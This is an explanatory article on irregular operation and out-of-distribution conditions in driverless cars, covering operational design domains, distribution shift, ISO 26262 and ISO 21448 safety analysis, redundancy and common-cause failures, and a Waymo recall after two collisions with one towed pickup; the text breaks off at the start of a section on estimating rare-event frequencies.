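# Irregular operation and out-of-distribution conditions in autonomous vehicles: detection, response and reliability engineering

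## How driverless cars work and what counts as irregular operation

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software, together called the automated driving system (ADS), do all the driving, with no human at the controls. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016, supplies much of the field's vocabulary and sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human still drives, with help. A Level 3 system drives by itself but may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such person as long as it stays within set limits of place, weather or time, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, are Level 4 vehicles. The title of Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*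 (2026) gives the American operator's own count of the distance its vehicles have driven.

Driverless cars usually encounter roughly the road conditions their engineers expected, but sometimes snow covers the lane markings or a power cut darkens every traffic light in a district. A car is in irregular operation when something its design depended on is no longer true. Its cameras, computers and brakes may all work as built, but it may still drive dangerously or stop where it blocks others. A more precise definition requires first describing how the car works, because each stage of its system depends on different conditions.

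### From camera frame to steering command

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer that receives frames from 13 cameras at once, together with data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves to measure both distance and speed. Each camera frame first goes to a custom chip, where neural networks use earlier frames to remove noise, which helps most in the dark. The networks also begin to combine the frame with the lidar and radar data, a step called sensor fusion.

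The sensors complement one another. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape, cameras capture the wording of signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. A condition that impairs one sensor may therefore leave another unaffected. Waymo concludes that safe autonomy at scale needs more than cameras, but some developers rely on cameras alone, and Waymo has a stake in that dispute.

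Next, perception turns measurements into a description of the scene. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, reduce this to two tasks, locating the car and working out what else is around it and where. Deep neural networks perform these tasks with a few basic operations. Classification assigns a category to an object, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Object detection finds each object in the frame and then classifies it. Semantic segmentation assigns a category to every pixel, so that one patch of grey is labelled road and the patch beside it pavement. The car also uses a detailed stored map. Waymo treats the map as one more input, which leaves computing power free for whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

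A Waymo speaker at the AI Engineer conference (2025) split the remaining decisions into prediction, which forecasts how the scene will develop, and planning, which chooses turns, acceleration and steering. If the frame shows a cyclist coming up behind a parked van, prediction might give a high chance that the cyclist swings out to pass the van. Planning would then pick a path, or trajectory, that slows the car and leaves a gap. Control then converts the trajectory into reference signals for low-level controllers, which move the steering and brakes electronically. All the computation runs on board, and the car updates its decisions within milliseconds.

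*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the same chain as "sense, understand, decide and act" and places machine learning in the two middle stages. Waymo also uses learned models earlier, in the sensor chip, and its stages are less distinct. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large learned components. A sensor fusion encoder quickly outputs objects and their attributes. A slower vision-language model interprets the scene by relating images to general knowledge of the kind found in text. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for instance, this model can signal in favour of another route even when the lanes are physically clear. Both feed a "world decoder" that forecasts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's own trajectory, so one network handles both prediction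 and planning. Waymo does not let the vision-language model steer because it considers such models too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning.

A separate validation layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer an independent, hard backstop, but it also uses learned techniques, and according to the 2025 description, the world decoder produces both the trajectories and signals used to validate them. Waymo does not state how much the planner and the checker share, which matters in irregular conditions because a trajectory can satisfy every limit in the scene as the car perceives it and still hit something that perception missed.

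Some researchers have tried to do without the intermediate steps. EMMA, a research model from Waymo, maps raw camera data directly to trajectories. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the Waymo team found EMMA was poor at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Waymo's production design keeps explicit objects, lanes and attributes between the encoder and the trajectory, partly so that other software can check them while the car drives. They also give engineers more to examine than a direct mapping would when they want to know whether the car has misread a scene.

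### The operational design domain and its edge

Engineers design a driverless car to drive only in a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). One example in SAE International's standard is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. *What happens when AI fails to deliver?*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, cites a second standard, PAS 1883, which sorts the conditions into environment (weather, light, airborne particles, connectivity), scenery (junctions, drivable area, special structures) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). An ODD for a city robotaxi would set a value or limit for each of these. Engineers can start with a small ODD and widen it as tests justify.

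The boundary of an ODD can be hard to identify during a drive. J3016 notes that some conditions change quickly, and gives the example of a Level 3 highway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the car continues by using its map, its other sensors or the path of the vehicle ahead, and this would not be considered an exit from the ODD. If the lines then disappear for longer, the system prompts the human to take over. The standard leaves the ADS to determine when a change has become serious. That is probably unavoidable in a car with no driver, but it means that the judgement depends on the same sensors and software that the condition may be degrading.

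A system's fallback is what it does when it can no longer drive as intended. J3016 calls for a fallback when a system failure prevents reliable driving or when the car exits its ODD. At Level 4, the ADS must be able to carry out the fallback without human help and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which the standard defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash. The car might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or return to its depot, depending on what has gone wrong and where.

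The car can also request help from a person elsewhere. J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice from a remote human when the ADS meets "a situation it cannot manage". The ADS keeps driving throughout. If the human steers and brakes in real time, J3016 classes that separately, as remote driving. The standard's first example of remote assistance is a Level 4 vehicle that comes upon unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way round. A remote assistant supplies a new path, and the vehicle follows it by itself.

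Under the standard, those roadworks are inside the ODD. The car is stuck, but neither of the two formal reasons for a fallback applies, because no part has failed and the car has not left its ODD.

### Training data and distribution shift

Cases like this arise because an ODD lists the conditions engineers intended the car to handle, but a learned model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may not match that list. An ODD may include light snow, for example, when the training set has very few images of it.

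Statistics gives an exact way to describe the mismatch. Let *x* be an input, such as a camera frame, and *y* the correct answer for it, such as "pedestrian". The training data are samples from a joint probability distribution, which one can split into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) says how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y | x) says which answer is right for a given input. Developers often assume that the inputs a car meets in use come from the same distribution as the training data, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Distribution shift is any departure from it. In the commonest textbook case, covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answers stay the same:

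p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), while p_train(y | x) = p_use(y | x)

The standard example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian stays the same, but the images have brightness and contrast values that were rare in the training data.

A detector's overall error rate can rise even when the model doesn't change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 10 percent at night. On a test set in which 95 percent of pedestrians appear by day, it misses 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 percent. In a fleet that meets half its pedestrians at night, it misses 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 percent, almost four times the rate correctly measured on the test set. This calculation requires a measured error rate for night-time, and no such measurement exists for a kind of input that appears in neither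 the training data nor the test data.

Two further shifts affect the labels. In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays fixed, as when electric scooters become more common in a city but look the same as before. Hodge and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a class appears that the model has no label for. In a concept shift, p(x) stays fixed while p(y | x) changes. If a city gave an existing kerb colour a new legal meaning, images of the kerb would look the same, but the old label would be wrong. A monitor that only compared new images with old ones would miss the change.

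Hodge and colleagues trace covariate shift to several causes that matter for road vehicles. A fault can alter the data, for example when a camera starts producing blurred images. Rain or fog can exceed the maximum that designers planned for. Some situations are too dangerous or expensive to record, so the training set under-represents them. Owners can also move a vehicle to a place it wasn't designed for. The paper's example is a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ.

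### A map of what the model does and does not cover

Hodge and colleagues show the ODD and the training data in one diagram. The largest region, W, is all the data the system could meet in the world. Inside W is C, the ODD, and inside C is M, the part of the ODD that the model covers. Scattered within M are small holes, labelled B, where the model makes errors despite that coverage. For a Level 5 vehicle, C would equal W.

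They illustrate the regions with a traffic-sign detector for a car that its makers intend for Europe.

- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. The designers never undertook to handle it.
- A rare European sign lies inside C but outside M. The car ought to read it, but the training set held so few pictures of it that the model did not learn it.
- Another European sign falls into B. Here the developers chose their training settings to get the highest overall score, and the model that resulted happens not to have learned this sign.

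All three signs could cause the same wrong output on the road, but the fixes differ. For the Chinese sign, the operator can keep the car in Europe, or the developer can do the work needed to widen the ODD. For the rare sign, the developer needs more pictures of it. For the third sign, the developer needs to change the model or the way it learns, because collecting only more general driving data might raise the average score again without correcting the error.

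An out-of-distribution (OOD) input usually means one unlike the training data. Hodge and colleagues count region B as out-of-distribution with respect to the model in the caption to their diagram, but later in the paper they describe it as in-distribution data that cause wrong inferences. The second description fits better where the training set contained plenty of examples. This matters in practice because software that measures how far an input lies from the training data would not be expected to flag an input close to that data.

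The diagram makes two other simplifications. It shows a single M, but a car runs many models, each with its own M, and one frame may fall inside M for the network that finds obstacles but outside M for the network that reads signs. It also shows definite boundaries, which nobody can draw for a real car. Developers can write down at least part of C, but they learn the shape of M and where the holes are only by testing and driving.

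### Defining irregular operation

J3016 defines "routine/normal operation" as operation by an ADS within its ODD while no failure that affects driving is occurring. By that definition, the car that misreads a rare European sign and the car that cannot get past unannounced roadworks are both in normal operation. J3016 does not define "irregular operation", and no other automotive standard appears to define it either. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is the technically equivalent international text, and ISO now lists it for revision.

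In aviation, the National Academies' *Guidebook for Airport Irregular Operations (IROPS) Contingency Planning* (2012) defines irregular operations as "exceptional events that require actions and/or capabilities beyond those considered usual" by airports, airlines and other providers. Its examples include snowstorms, earthquakes, power outages and security breaches. The term is still in use. Missoula Montana Airport first wrote its *Irregular Operations Contingency Plan* in 2012 and last revised it in November 2025. Such plans deal mostly with stranded people. The Transportation Research Board's *Planning for Irregular Operations* lists tarmac delays, crowded terminals and staffing outside normal hours among their subjects.

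The aviation concept only partly applies to driverless cars. In both fields, the cause may lie entirely outside the machine, with every part working properly. But airport staff can see a snowstorm coming, and the guidebook asks each organisation to agree in advance on "trigger events", the warning signs at which people should start preparing. A driverless car may have to act on the first sensor frame that shows any evidence of trouble. The aviation term also describes a disrupted service, whereas for a car the first concern is whether its next few seconds of driving are safe.

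A working definition of irregular operation in automated driving is driving while a condition the design relied on does not hold, whether or not any part is broken. Leaving the operational design domain (ODD) qualifies because the design relied on the vehicle staying inside it. An unfamiliar input inside the ODD also qualifies because the design relied on the model having learned from similar inputs. A broken camera qualifies too, although engineers have older and better methods for dealing with broken parts.

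One weakness of the definition is that many of the conditions a design relies on are never written down. Engineers may not realise they assumed the traffic lights would have power until the lights go out, so some irregular operation will be recognisable only afterwards. The definition also does not mention danger, so a car can be in irregular operation without coming to harm, or crash in exactly the conditions its designers assumed.

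### Where irregular conditions come from

Grouping the conditions by source helps, because the source often decides who could know about the problem and how early.

Weather and road surface conditions can cause irregular operation, for example when snow covers part of a stop sign or a road floods. Fraunhofer IKS observes that people infer the whole sign from the visible part and its surroundings, while a conventional image-recognition network builds up from visual patterns and does not also reason from context. Vision-language models may have narrowed this gap since then.

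Irregular operation includes infrastructure failures. A power cut, for example, can leave a junction without working signals, as happened at many junctions at once in the San Francisco blackout. The car's map and camera both correctly identify a traffic light, but the light shows no colour.

**Temporary road layouts.** A road crew may close a lane and mark a new path with cones before anyone updates the map. The unannounced roadworks mentioned in J3016 are an example, and freeway construction zones present the same problem at higher speed.

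**People with authority over traffic.** An officer at a collision may wave the car through a red light. Waymo gives an officer's hand signals as an example of why it added vision-language models, since a gesture's meaning depends on its surroundings. J3016 mentions a harder case, an officer telling drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a particular stop sign. A system without microphones, or without software for spoken instructions, could not receive that message.

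**Unusual objects and behaviour.** J3016 gives the example of an empty bag lying in the lane. The ADS detects an object that seems too large to drive over, and it stops until a remote assistant looks through the cameras and tells it to proceed. Stopping is reasonable on the evidence the car has, but it leaves the vehicle standing in traffic when it could have continued.

**Degraded sensors or maps.** As a camera's mounting loosens with age, vibration blurs the images. The camera still delivers them on time, so a check that only confirms data are arriving would miss the problem. A map degrades when the road changes and the map isn't updated, for example when it still shows a route across a closed bridge.

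**Lost communications.** A car may enter an area with no mobile signal. Waymo's cars make driving decisions on board, so losing the link need not affect steering or braking. It does cut off remote assistance, but this may not matter until the car needs help, for example at a set of traffic cones.

These sources overlap in practice. One storm can flood a street, knock out its traffic lights and overload the phone network, cutting the car off from human help when that help would be most useful.

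### Rare, unfamiliar, outside the domain, hard

A driving condition can be rare, unfamiliar to a model, outside the ODD, or difficult. These are different properties, but discussions of difficult driving conditions tend to combine them. Waymo, for example, groups together "rare, novel, and complex semantic scenarios", and the same event is often all three. Rarity is how seldom something occurs per mile. Unfamiliarity depends on how an input compares with one model's training. Whether a condition lies outside the ODD depends on what the designers specified, and difficulty depends on what the whole car can do in the time it has. Each of the four invented scenes in the table has only one of these properties.

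| Scene | Rare | Unfamiliar to the model | Outside the ODD | Hard to handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sofa in the lane of an otherwise empty road, after extensive simulation of such obstacles | Yes | No | No | No |
| City buses in a new paint scheme | No | Yes | No | No |
| A quiet street one block past the service boundary | No | No | Yes | No |
| An unprotected left turn across dense oncoming traffic | No | No | No | Yes |

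Few drivers ever encounter a sofa on the road, but a developer can simulate thousands of them, and if the next lane is empty the car only has to slow down and go around. After the changeover, the car passes dozens of repainted buses a day, and they all look different from the buses in its training images. Lidar still detects the shape and size of a bus, though, and the right response has not changed. The street past the service boundary may be indistinguishable from the one before it, but the operator has not approved it yet, perhaps because a permit is pending. The left turn is within the ODD and appears often in the training data, but it remains difficult because the outcome depends on what a dozen other drivers decide to do. Robotaxis have also had trouble with stopped school buses, which are common on American roads.

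Of the four cases, only the buses and the street beyond the boundary are irregular operation under the working definition. Neither is dangerous as described, while the left turn is the most likely of the four to end in a collision.

Each property also calls for different evidence. Miles of driving show how often something occurs, but are weak evidence of whether a particular network has learned it. An OOD detector might flag every repainted bus but miss a badly judged left turn. A location check would catch only the boundary case in the table. Rarity also depends on how much driving is counted. Waymo says that its fleet deals with one-in-a-million events weekly, so an event that most human drivers will never see can be routine for an operator with enough cars.

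## Why component fault rates do not describe irregular conditions

Engineers have long described how machine parts fail by the number of failures per hour. They assign a failure rate to each part, such as a brake controller or a power supply, and combine these rates to get one for the whole machine. This method depends on assumptions about how parts fail, and most of them don't hold for irregular conditions such as flooded roads and dark traffic lights.

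### Failure rates for parts

The simplest model gives a part a constant failure rate λ, in failures per hour. A part that works at the start of an hour then has the same small chance of failing during that hour whether it is new or five years old. The probability that it survives to time *t* is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

and the probability that it has failed by then is 1 − R(t), which is close to λt when λt is small. Rates for electronic parts are so low that engineers count them in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure in a billion hours.

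ISO 26262 is the automotive standard for functional safety, which concerns danger from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in situations where that could happen, and how well the people involved could control it. These ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the most demanding. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the hardware target as 10 FIT at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL B and C. The target covers random hardware failures that violate a given safety goal, such as preventing the car from braking hard without cause.

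A worked example in *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine) assumes a vehicle operates for 9,500 hours in its life. At 10 FIT, the chance of a failure in that time is 10 × 10⁻⁹ × 9,500 = 0.000095, or about one car in 10,500.

A technical note from Texas Instruments (2020) lists two more targets for ASIL D, a single-point fault metric of at least 99 percent and a latent fault metric of at least 90 percent. The first allows at most 1 percent of the hardware's failure rate to come from faults that violate the safety goal on their own. The second allows at most 10 percent of the remaining rate to come from faults that stay hidden until another fault occurs.

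Engineers often use a fault tree to estimate a system's failure probability from those of its parts. In the magazine's example, an indicator fails to light if a resistor fails open, if a capacitor short-circuits, or if both of its lamps burn out. Any one of these is enough, so the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when all are small. For the lamps, the analyst multiplies the two probabilities of burning out, because both lamps must fail. This is correct only if the lamps fail independently.

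### What the figures assume

The constant rate is itself an approximation. Failure rates often follow a "bathtub curve": high at first because of manufacturing flaws, then low and steady, then rising as parts wear out. The Weibull function describes each phase with one formula,

h(t) = αλ(λt)^(α−1)

where *h* is the failure rate at age *t*. The rate falls with age if α is below 1, stays constant if α equals 1, and rises if α is above 1. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, estimated rates from Germany's regular vehicle inspections. Brake defects rose from about 620 per billion hours in cars under three years old to about 1,900 in cars over nine, and steering defects rose almost fourteenfold. These are defects that inspectors recorded, many of them presumably minor, so they are not comparable with the 10 FIT target. They do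 show why age is a sensible variable for mechanical parts.

Fault-rate methods also require engineers to know what each part should do and to have measured how often it fails. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes this point about failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. Because the method starts from parts, it misses failures that emerge only from the behaviour of the whole system.

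Software also violates the assumption that failures are random, because every copy of a program normally makes the same mistake when given the same input and internal state. ISO 26262 classes this as a systematic failure, and *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that existing standards therefore set no probability targets for software. The paper still argues for such targets for components that learn from data. Systematic faults also add to a system's overall failure rate, and engineers can try to forecast how often they will be activated. A probability can apply even to a deterministic program because the inputs it receives on the road are more or less random.

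Finally, ISO 26262 assumes that a car is safe if it does what its specification requires. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses potholes to illustrate the problem with this assumption. If nobody wrote a requirement for the car to slow down on bad surfaces, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, so the ISO 26262 analysis will not assess it and no safety mechanism will follow. The paper describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

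### How a working car behaves dangerously

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this gap. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, or limits in a system that works as built. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes two types of insufficiency, incomplete requirements and insufficiently capable technology. An insufficiency can remain in a car for years without effect, because it produces hazardous behaviour only when the car meets a triggering condition, a specific circumstance on the road that activates it.

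*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) adds a step inside the car between the triggering condition and hazardous behaviour. The condition makes one element, such as an object detector, produce a wrong output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. This step matters because later software may still catch the error. Hazardous behaviour causes harm only if someone or something is in the way.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) describes a car following a truck with plates of ice on its roof. Nothing in the car is broken, but its sensors can barely observe what the truck is carrying, which is a performance insufficiency. The car therefore keeps its ordinary distance even when there is ice on the roof. Failing to leave more room is the hazardous behaviour, and it does no damage until the ice slides off. In a variant, also with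 nothing broken, the car does react to the falling ice but swerves towards a vehicle in the next lane because its designers specified a poor evasive manoeuvre.

Perception errors also fit badly into a framework that expects engineers to remove every fault they find. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre. Enough testing will always find cases where a real perception system violates this requirement. Developers can make such cases rarer, but they can't rule out that a new combination of light, clothing and weather will produce another. They therefore need to know how often the remaining cases will hurt someone.

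ISO 21448 only partly helps with that. Putze and colleagues found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all use the term. They propose defining it as "behavior of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", and define "hazard" in terms of harm alone to avoid circularity. They also object that the standard's initial risk evaluation leaves out how often the car is exposed to a hazardous situation, and that the main clauses allow a purely qualitative assessment. Anyone who wants a quantitative risk estimate has to develop much of the calculation themselves.

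### A harm rate built from conditions

The calculation starts with a single condition. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, take from ISO 21448 a formula that multiplies how often a triggering condition occurs by the probability that the system behaves wrongly when it does. Werling and colleagues multiply further, by the probability of a collision and then of an injury. Putze and colleagues sum over all the known chains that lead to the same harm. In simplified notation, the result is

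harm rate = Σ f_i · p_i · q_i

Here *f_i* is how many times per hour the car meets condition *i*, *p_i* is the chance that it then behaves wrongly, and *q_i* is the chance that this behaviour leads to harm. A wrong manoeuvre may be harmless if, for example, the road is empty or another driver brakes.

The table applies the formula to one car model in two cities, using invented numbers. The car has the same hardware and software in both cities, and *p* and *q* are also the same to keep the example simple.

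| Condition | Wrong behaviour (*p*) | Harm not prevented (*q*) | Met per million hours: dry city / wet city | Harm per billion hours: dry city / wet city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones contradict the map | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 20,000 / 20,000 | 200 / 200 |
| Flooded lane | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 10 / 1,000 | 20 / 2,000 |
| Traffic lights without power | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 | 100 / 500 | 10 / 50 |
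| Total | | | | 230 / 2,250 |

Moving the car from the dry city to the wet one makes it almost ten times as dangerous, although no part has changed or aged. In the wet city, a new car and an old one have the same rate, apart from any effect of sensor wear. The rate will also differ between January and July if most of the floods come in one season, and it can change suddenly when the developer installs new software. An hour of driving is therefore a poor unit unless one also specifies when and where the driving takes place.

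The formula also separates the ways of reducing the danger. Better software lowers *p*, slower driving may lower *q*, and an operator can lower *f* by keeping cars away from the condition. If the operator in the wet city avoided nine floods in ten, the total would fall from 2,250 to 450 with no change to the car. Waymo took a similar approach in April 2026 after one of its empty cars detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The interim remedy restricted when and where the cars could drive, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

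A system's own decisions also affect *f*. Putze and colleagues point out that a car will follow trucks more often if its ODD is limited to traffic jams or its route planner prefers highways. This gives it more chances to encounter falling ice, so it is risky to take exposure figures from human drivers or an earlier system.

Converting such exposures into component-style rates loses information. For example, Richter and colleagues derive a weather-related "failure rate" of 2.35 × 10⁻⁵ per hour from national crash statistics and list it among the factors that can contribute to failures in autonomous vehicles. The arithmetic is right, but the figure averages over every climate in the United States and over vehicles that humans were driving, so it would not predict the rate for a robotaxi in Phoenix or in Boston.

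Werling and colleagues use the product above for hazards that start with a brief encounter, such as another vehicle suddenly cutting in, which they call discrete mode. For a continuous task such as following a truck, they multiply the share of driving time spent on the task by the rate of wrong behaviour per hour of that task. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes a related distinction in older safety standards, which use failures per use for rarely used functions and failures per hour for constantly used ones.

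The sum may count one crash twice when conditions overlap, as they often do in a storm, so Putze and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. That bound is safe only if each *p* reflects the combinations a car really meets, because a car that copes with water and with dark signals separately may fail when it meets both. A more serious weakness is that the sum includes only the conditions somebody has thought of, and Putze and colleagues have to assume that harm arises only through chains already identified. Even for a listed condition, *f* is hard to estimate when the condition occurs once in many thousands of hours.

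### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers often protect a machine against failing parts by duplicating them. The same approach seems attractive for perception. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the car brakes if either detects the person. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian with probability

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million.

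Now suppose that one miss in twenty on each channel comes from a condition that defeats both, perhaps dense fog. The shared misses alone have a probability of

1/20 × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million,

which is 500 times higher. The other nineteen misses in twenty are still independent, but together they add less than 1 in 100 million. Separate tests of the two channels would not reveal the problem, because each still misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000. Engineers could even eliminate every independent miss and the joint rate would hardly move. Failures of this kind, in which several channels fail from one shared cause, are common-cause failures.

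The general formula for two channels with the same miss probability *p* is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The example corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured correlations between neural networks that classified the same images. Even when they gave the networks different training data, architectures and starting weights, the correlation stayed close to 0.60. At that level, a second channel would remove only about 40 percent of the first one's misses.

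That figure probably does not apply directly to cars. The researchers used small academic datasets, including handwritten characters, on which errors are far more common than 1 in 10,000. Networks given the same image are also more likely to fail together than a camera and a radar, which respond to different physical signals. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving the networks different projections of three-dimensional digits. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to give the full benefit of independence. They could also train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but this made the individual networks less accurate.

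This dispute matters because independence makes a very low failure rate look provable. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aimed for one accident from such errors or failures in a billion hours. They considered it unrealistic to test a whole system for that long, so they proposed combining three separately engineered subsystems that use different technologies. Their argument relied on a form of independence between the subsystems' errors, and they said that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors.

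Werling and colleagues show how much less testing is needed if sensors are assumed to fail independently. In their example, a car brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. Under the independence assumption, and after allowing for the small sample, they estimate that the combined system fails in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 stops without a failure.

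But suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition that blinds two of the sensors. The failure probability is then about ten times the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 encounters has less than a 10 percent chance of containing such a case. Assuming independence reduced the amount of test data needed, so the smaller data set can't do much to confirm that assumption. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their full method includes a separate study of dependent performance. Betschinske and colleagues likewise conclude that developers should take credit for redundancy only where the channels share no failure modes, including identical functional deficiencies.

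### One software version, two collisions

Common causes also act across a fleet. One car's brakes can fail without affecting another's, but cars that run the same software have the same functional insufficiencies, and any of them that meets the triggering condition may behave wrongly.

Two Waymo cars struck the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turn lane, pulling the pickup, which faced backwards. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup hung at an angle and partly occupied the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the pickup, which was still straddling the lanes.

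Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that neither car carried riders, nobody was hurt and the vehicles had only minor damage. Waymo attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led its system to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. According to the filing, the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned at a significant angle, so the pickup did not track behind the tow truck as a towed vehicle normally would.

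These details fit the ISO 21448 chain closely. The odd towing geometry was the triggering condition, and the faulty motion prediction was the insufficiency. Waymo's explanation involves no broken part. Another kind of sensor might not have helped, because the error Waymo describes was in predicting where the pickup would go.

In Phoenix, coming up behind the same tow truck was enough to cause the second collision. A fault-rate calculation leaves out this shared condition and makes the collision look almost impossible. The filing covers 444 driving systems. If all of them had run continuously, each with a hardware failure rate of 10 FIT, the fleet would have averaged one failure in about 26 years, and the chance of another car failing within ten minutes of the first would have been less than one in a million.

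The two collisions were also not independent, because the same tow truck caused both. The example method that Betschinske and colleagues draw from ISO 21448 assumes a Poisson distribution, which requires events to occur independently. An analyst who counted the Phoenix collisions as two independent failures would overstate how often cars meet such a truck and miss how likely they are to hit it when they do. Two collisions are too few to estimate that likelihood precisely, especially since Waymo did not say in either account how many of its cars passed the truck safely.

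One advantage of shared software is that a single correction can reach every car. Waymo updated all the affected systems between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024. Its recall filing listed the whole population as defective, including cars that had never encountered such a tow truck.

### Keeping the fault rates

Hardware analysis is still necessary because sensors, power supplies, brakes and computers fail. Texas Instruments notes that warning a driver about a hardware fault gives some control over its effects. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it has to control those effects itself.

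Road-test records suggest that hardware and actuation problems account for a small share of disengagements, cases in which the automation stopped driving or a test driver took over. Richter and colleagues sorted 2,629 disengagements from California's reports for December 2020 to November 2021. They put 1,229 under perception, 1,048 under decision and control, 137 under actuation (the machinery that carries out steering and braking commands) and 53 under hardware. These shares are only indicative, because the data are old, the companies supplied the underlying descriptions, and test drivers often take over as a precaution.

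The same records suggest that a car can detect hardware faults more easily than perception errors. The automation initiated 48 of the 53 hardware disengagements, but only 91 of the 1,229 that concerned perception. Test drivers initiated the rest. A computer can check whether a voltage is within range or a sensor is still sending data, but it is much harder for it to check whether it has perceived the scene correctly.

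Developers can combine the two analyses, as Werling and colleagues do, by starting with dangerous behaviour and leaving its cause open. Unnecessary hard braking, for instance, might come from a software bug, a flipped bit in a chip or a misclassified object, but a driver behind faces the same danger in each case. The team first works out how often each behaviour could injure someone and sets a limit for it. It then designs the system and analyses each type of cause with a suitable method. Fault trees cover random hardware failures, and the ISO 26262 development process covers software bugs. For perception errors, the team measures how performance varies with weather, traffic and other factors, then simulates large numbers of drives. Finally, it adds up the risk over all hazardous scenarios and compares the total with a criterion such as the injury rate of human drivers.

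The paper describes the two standards as hard to use side by side, which is part of the reason for this approach. Under ISO 21448, developers of highly automated systems are expected to break a limit for the whole vehicle into requirements for its components, but the paper considers the standard vague about how to do this. The approach helped to get a real product approved, which counts in its favour, but that product works only in motorway jams and has far fewer conditions to analyse than a robotaxi in a city.

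The analyses of hardware faults and irregular conditions also have to be combined, because a fault can make a condition more dangerous. For example, a car might miss 1 stopped vehicle in 10,000 in fog when its radar works, and 1 in 100 when the radar has failed (these numbers are also invented). If the car detects radar failures promptly and drives without radar for only 1 hour in 10,000, its average miss rate in fog rises by about 1 percent. If the failures go unnoticed and the car drives without radar for 1 hour in 100, the miss rate doubles. Engineers could not calculate either increase from the radar's failure rate or the frequency of fog alone.

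## Estimating how often rare conditions occur

The harm-rate sum requires a frequency for every condition, but a fleet may have encountered some of the dangerous ones only a few times or never. Statistical methods can still put limits on these frequencies, and how tight the limits are depends on how many separate encounters the data contain and how closely the data resemble future driving.

### What a run without failures can show

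Suppose an event has the same small probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no events at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record, set that chance to 5 percent:

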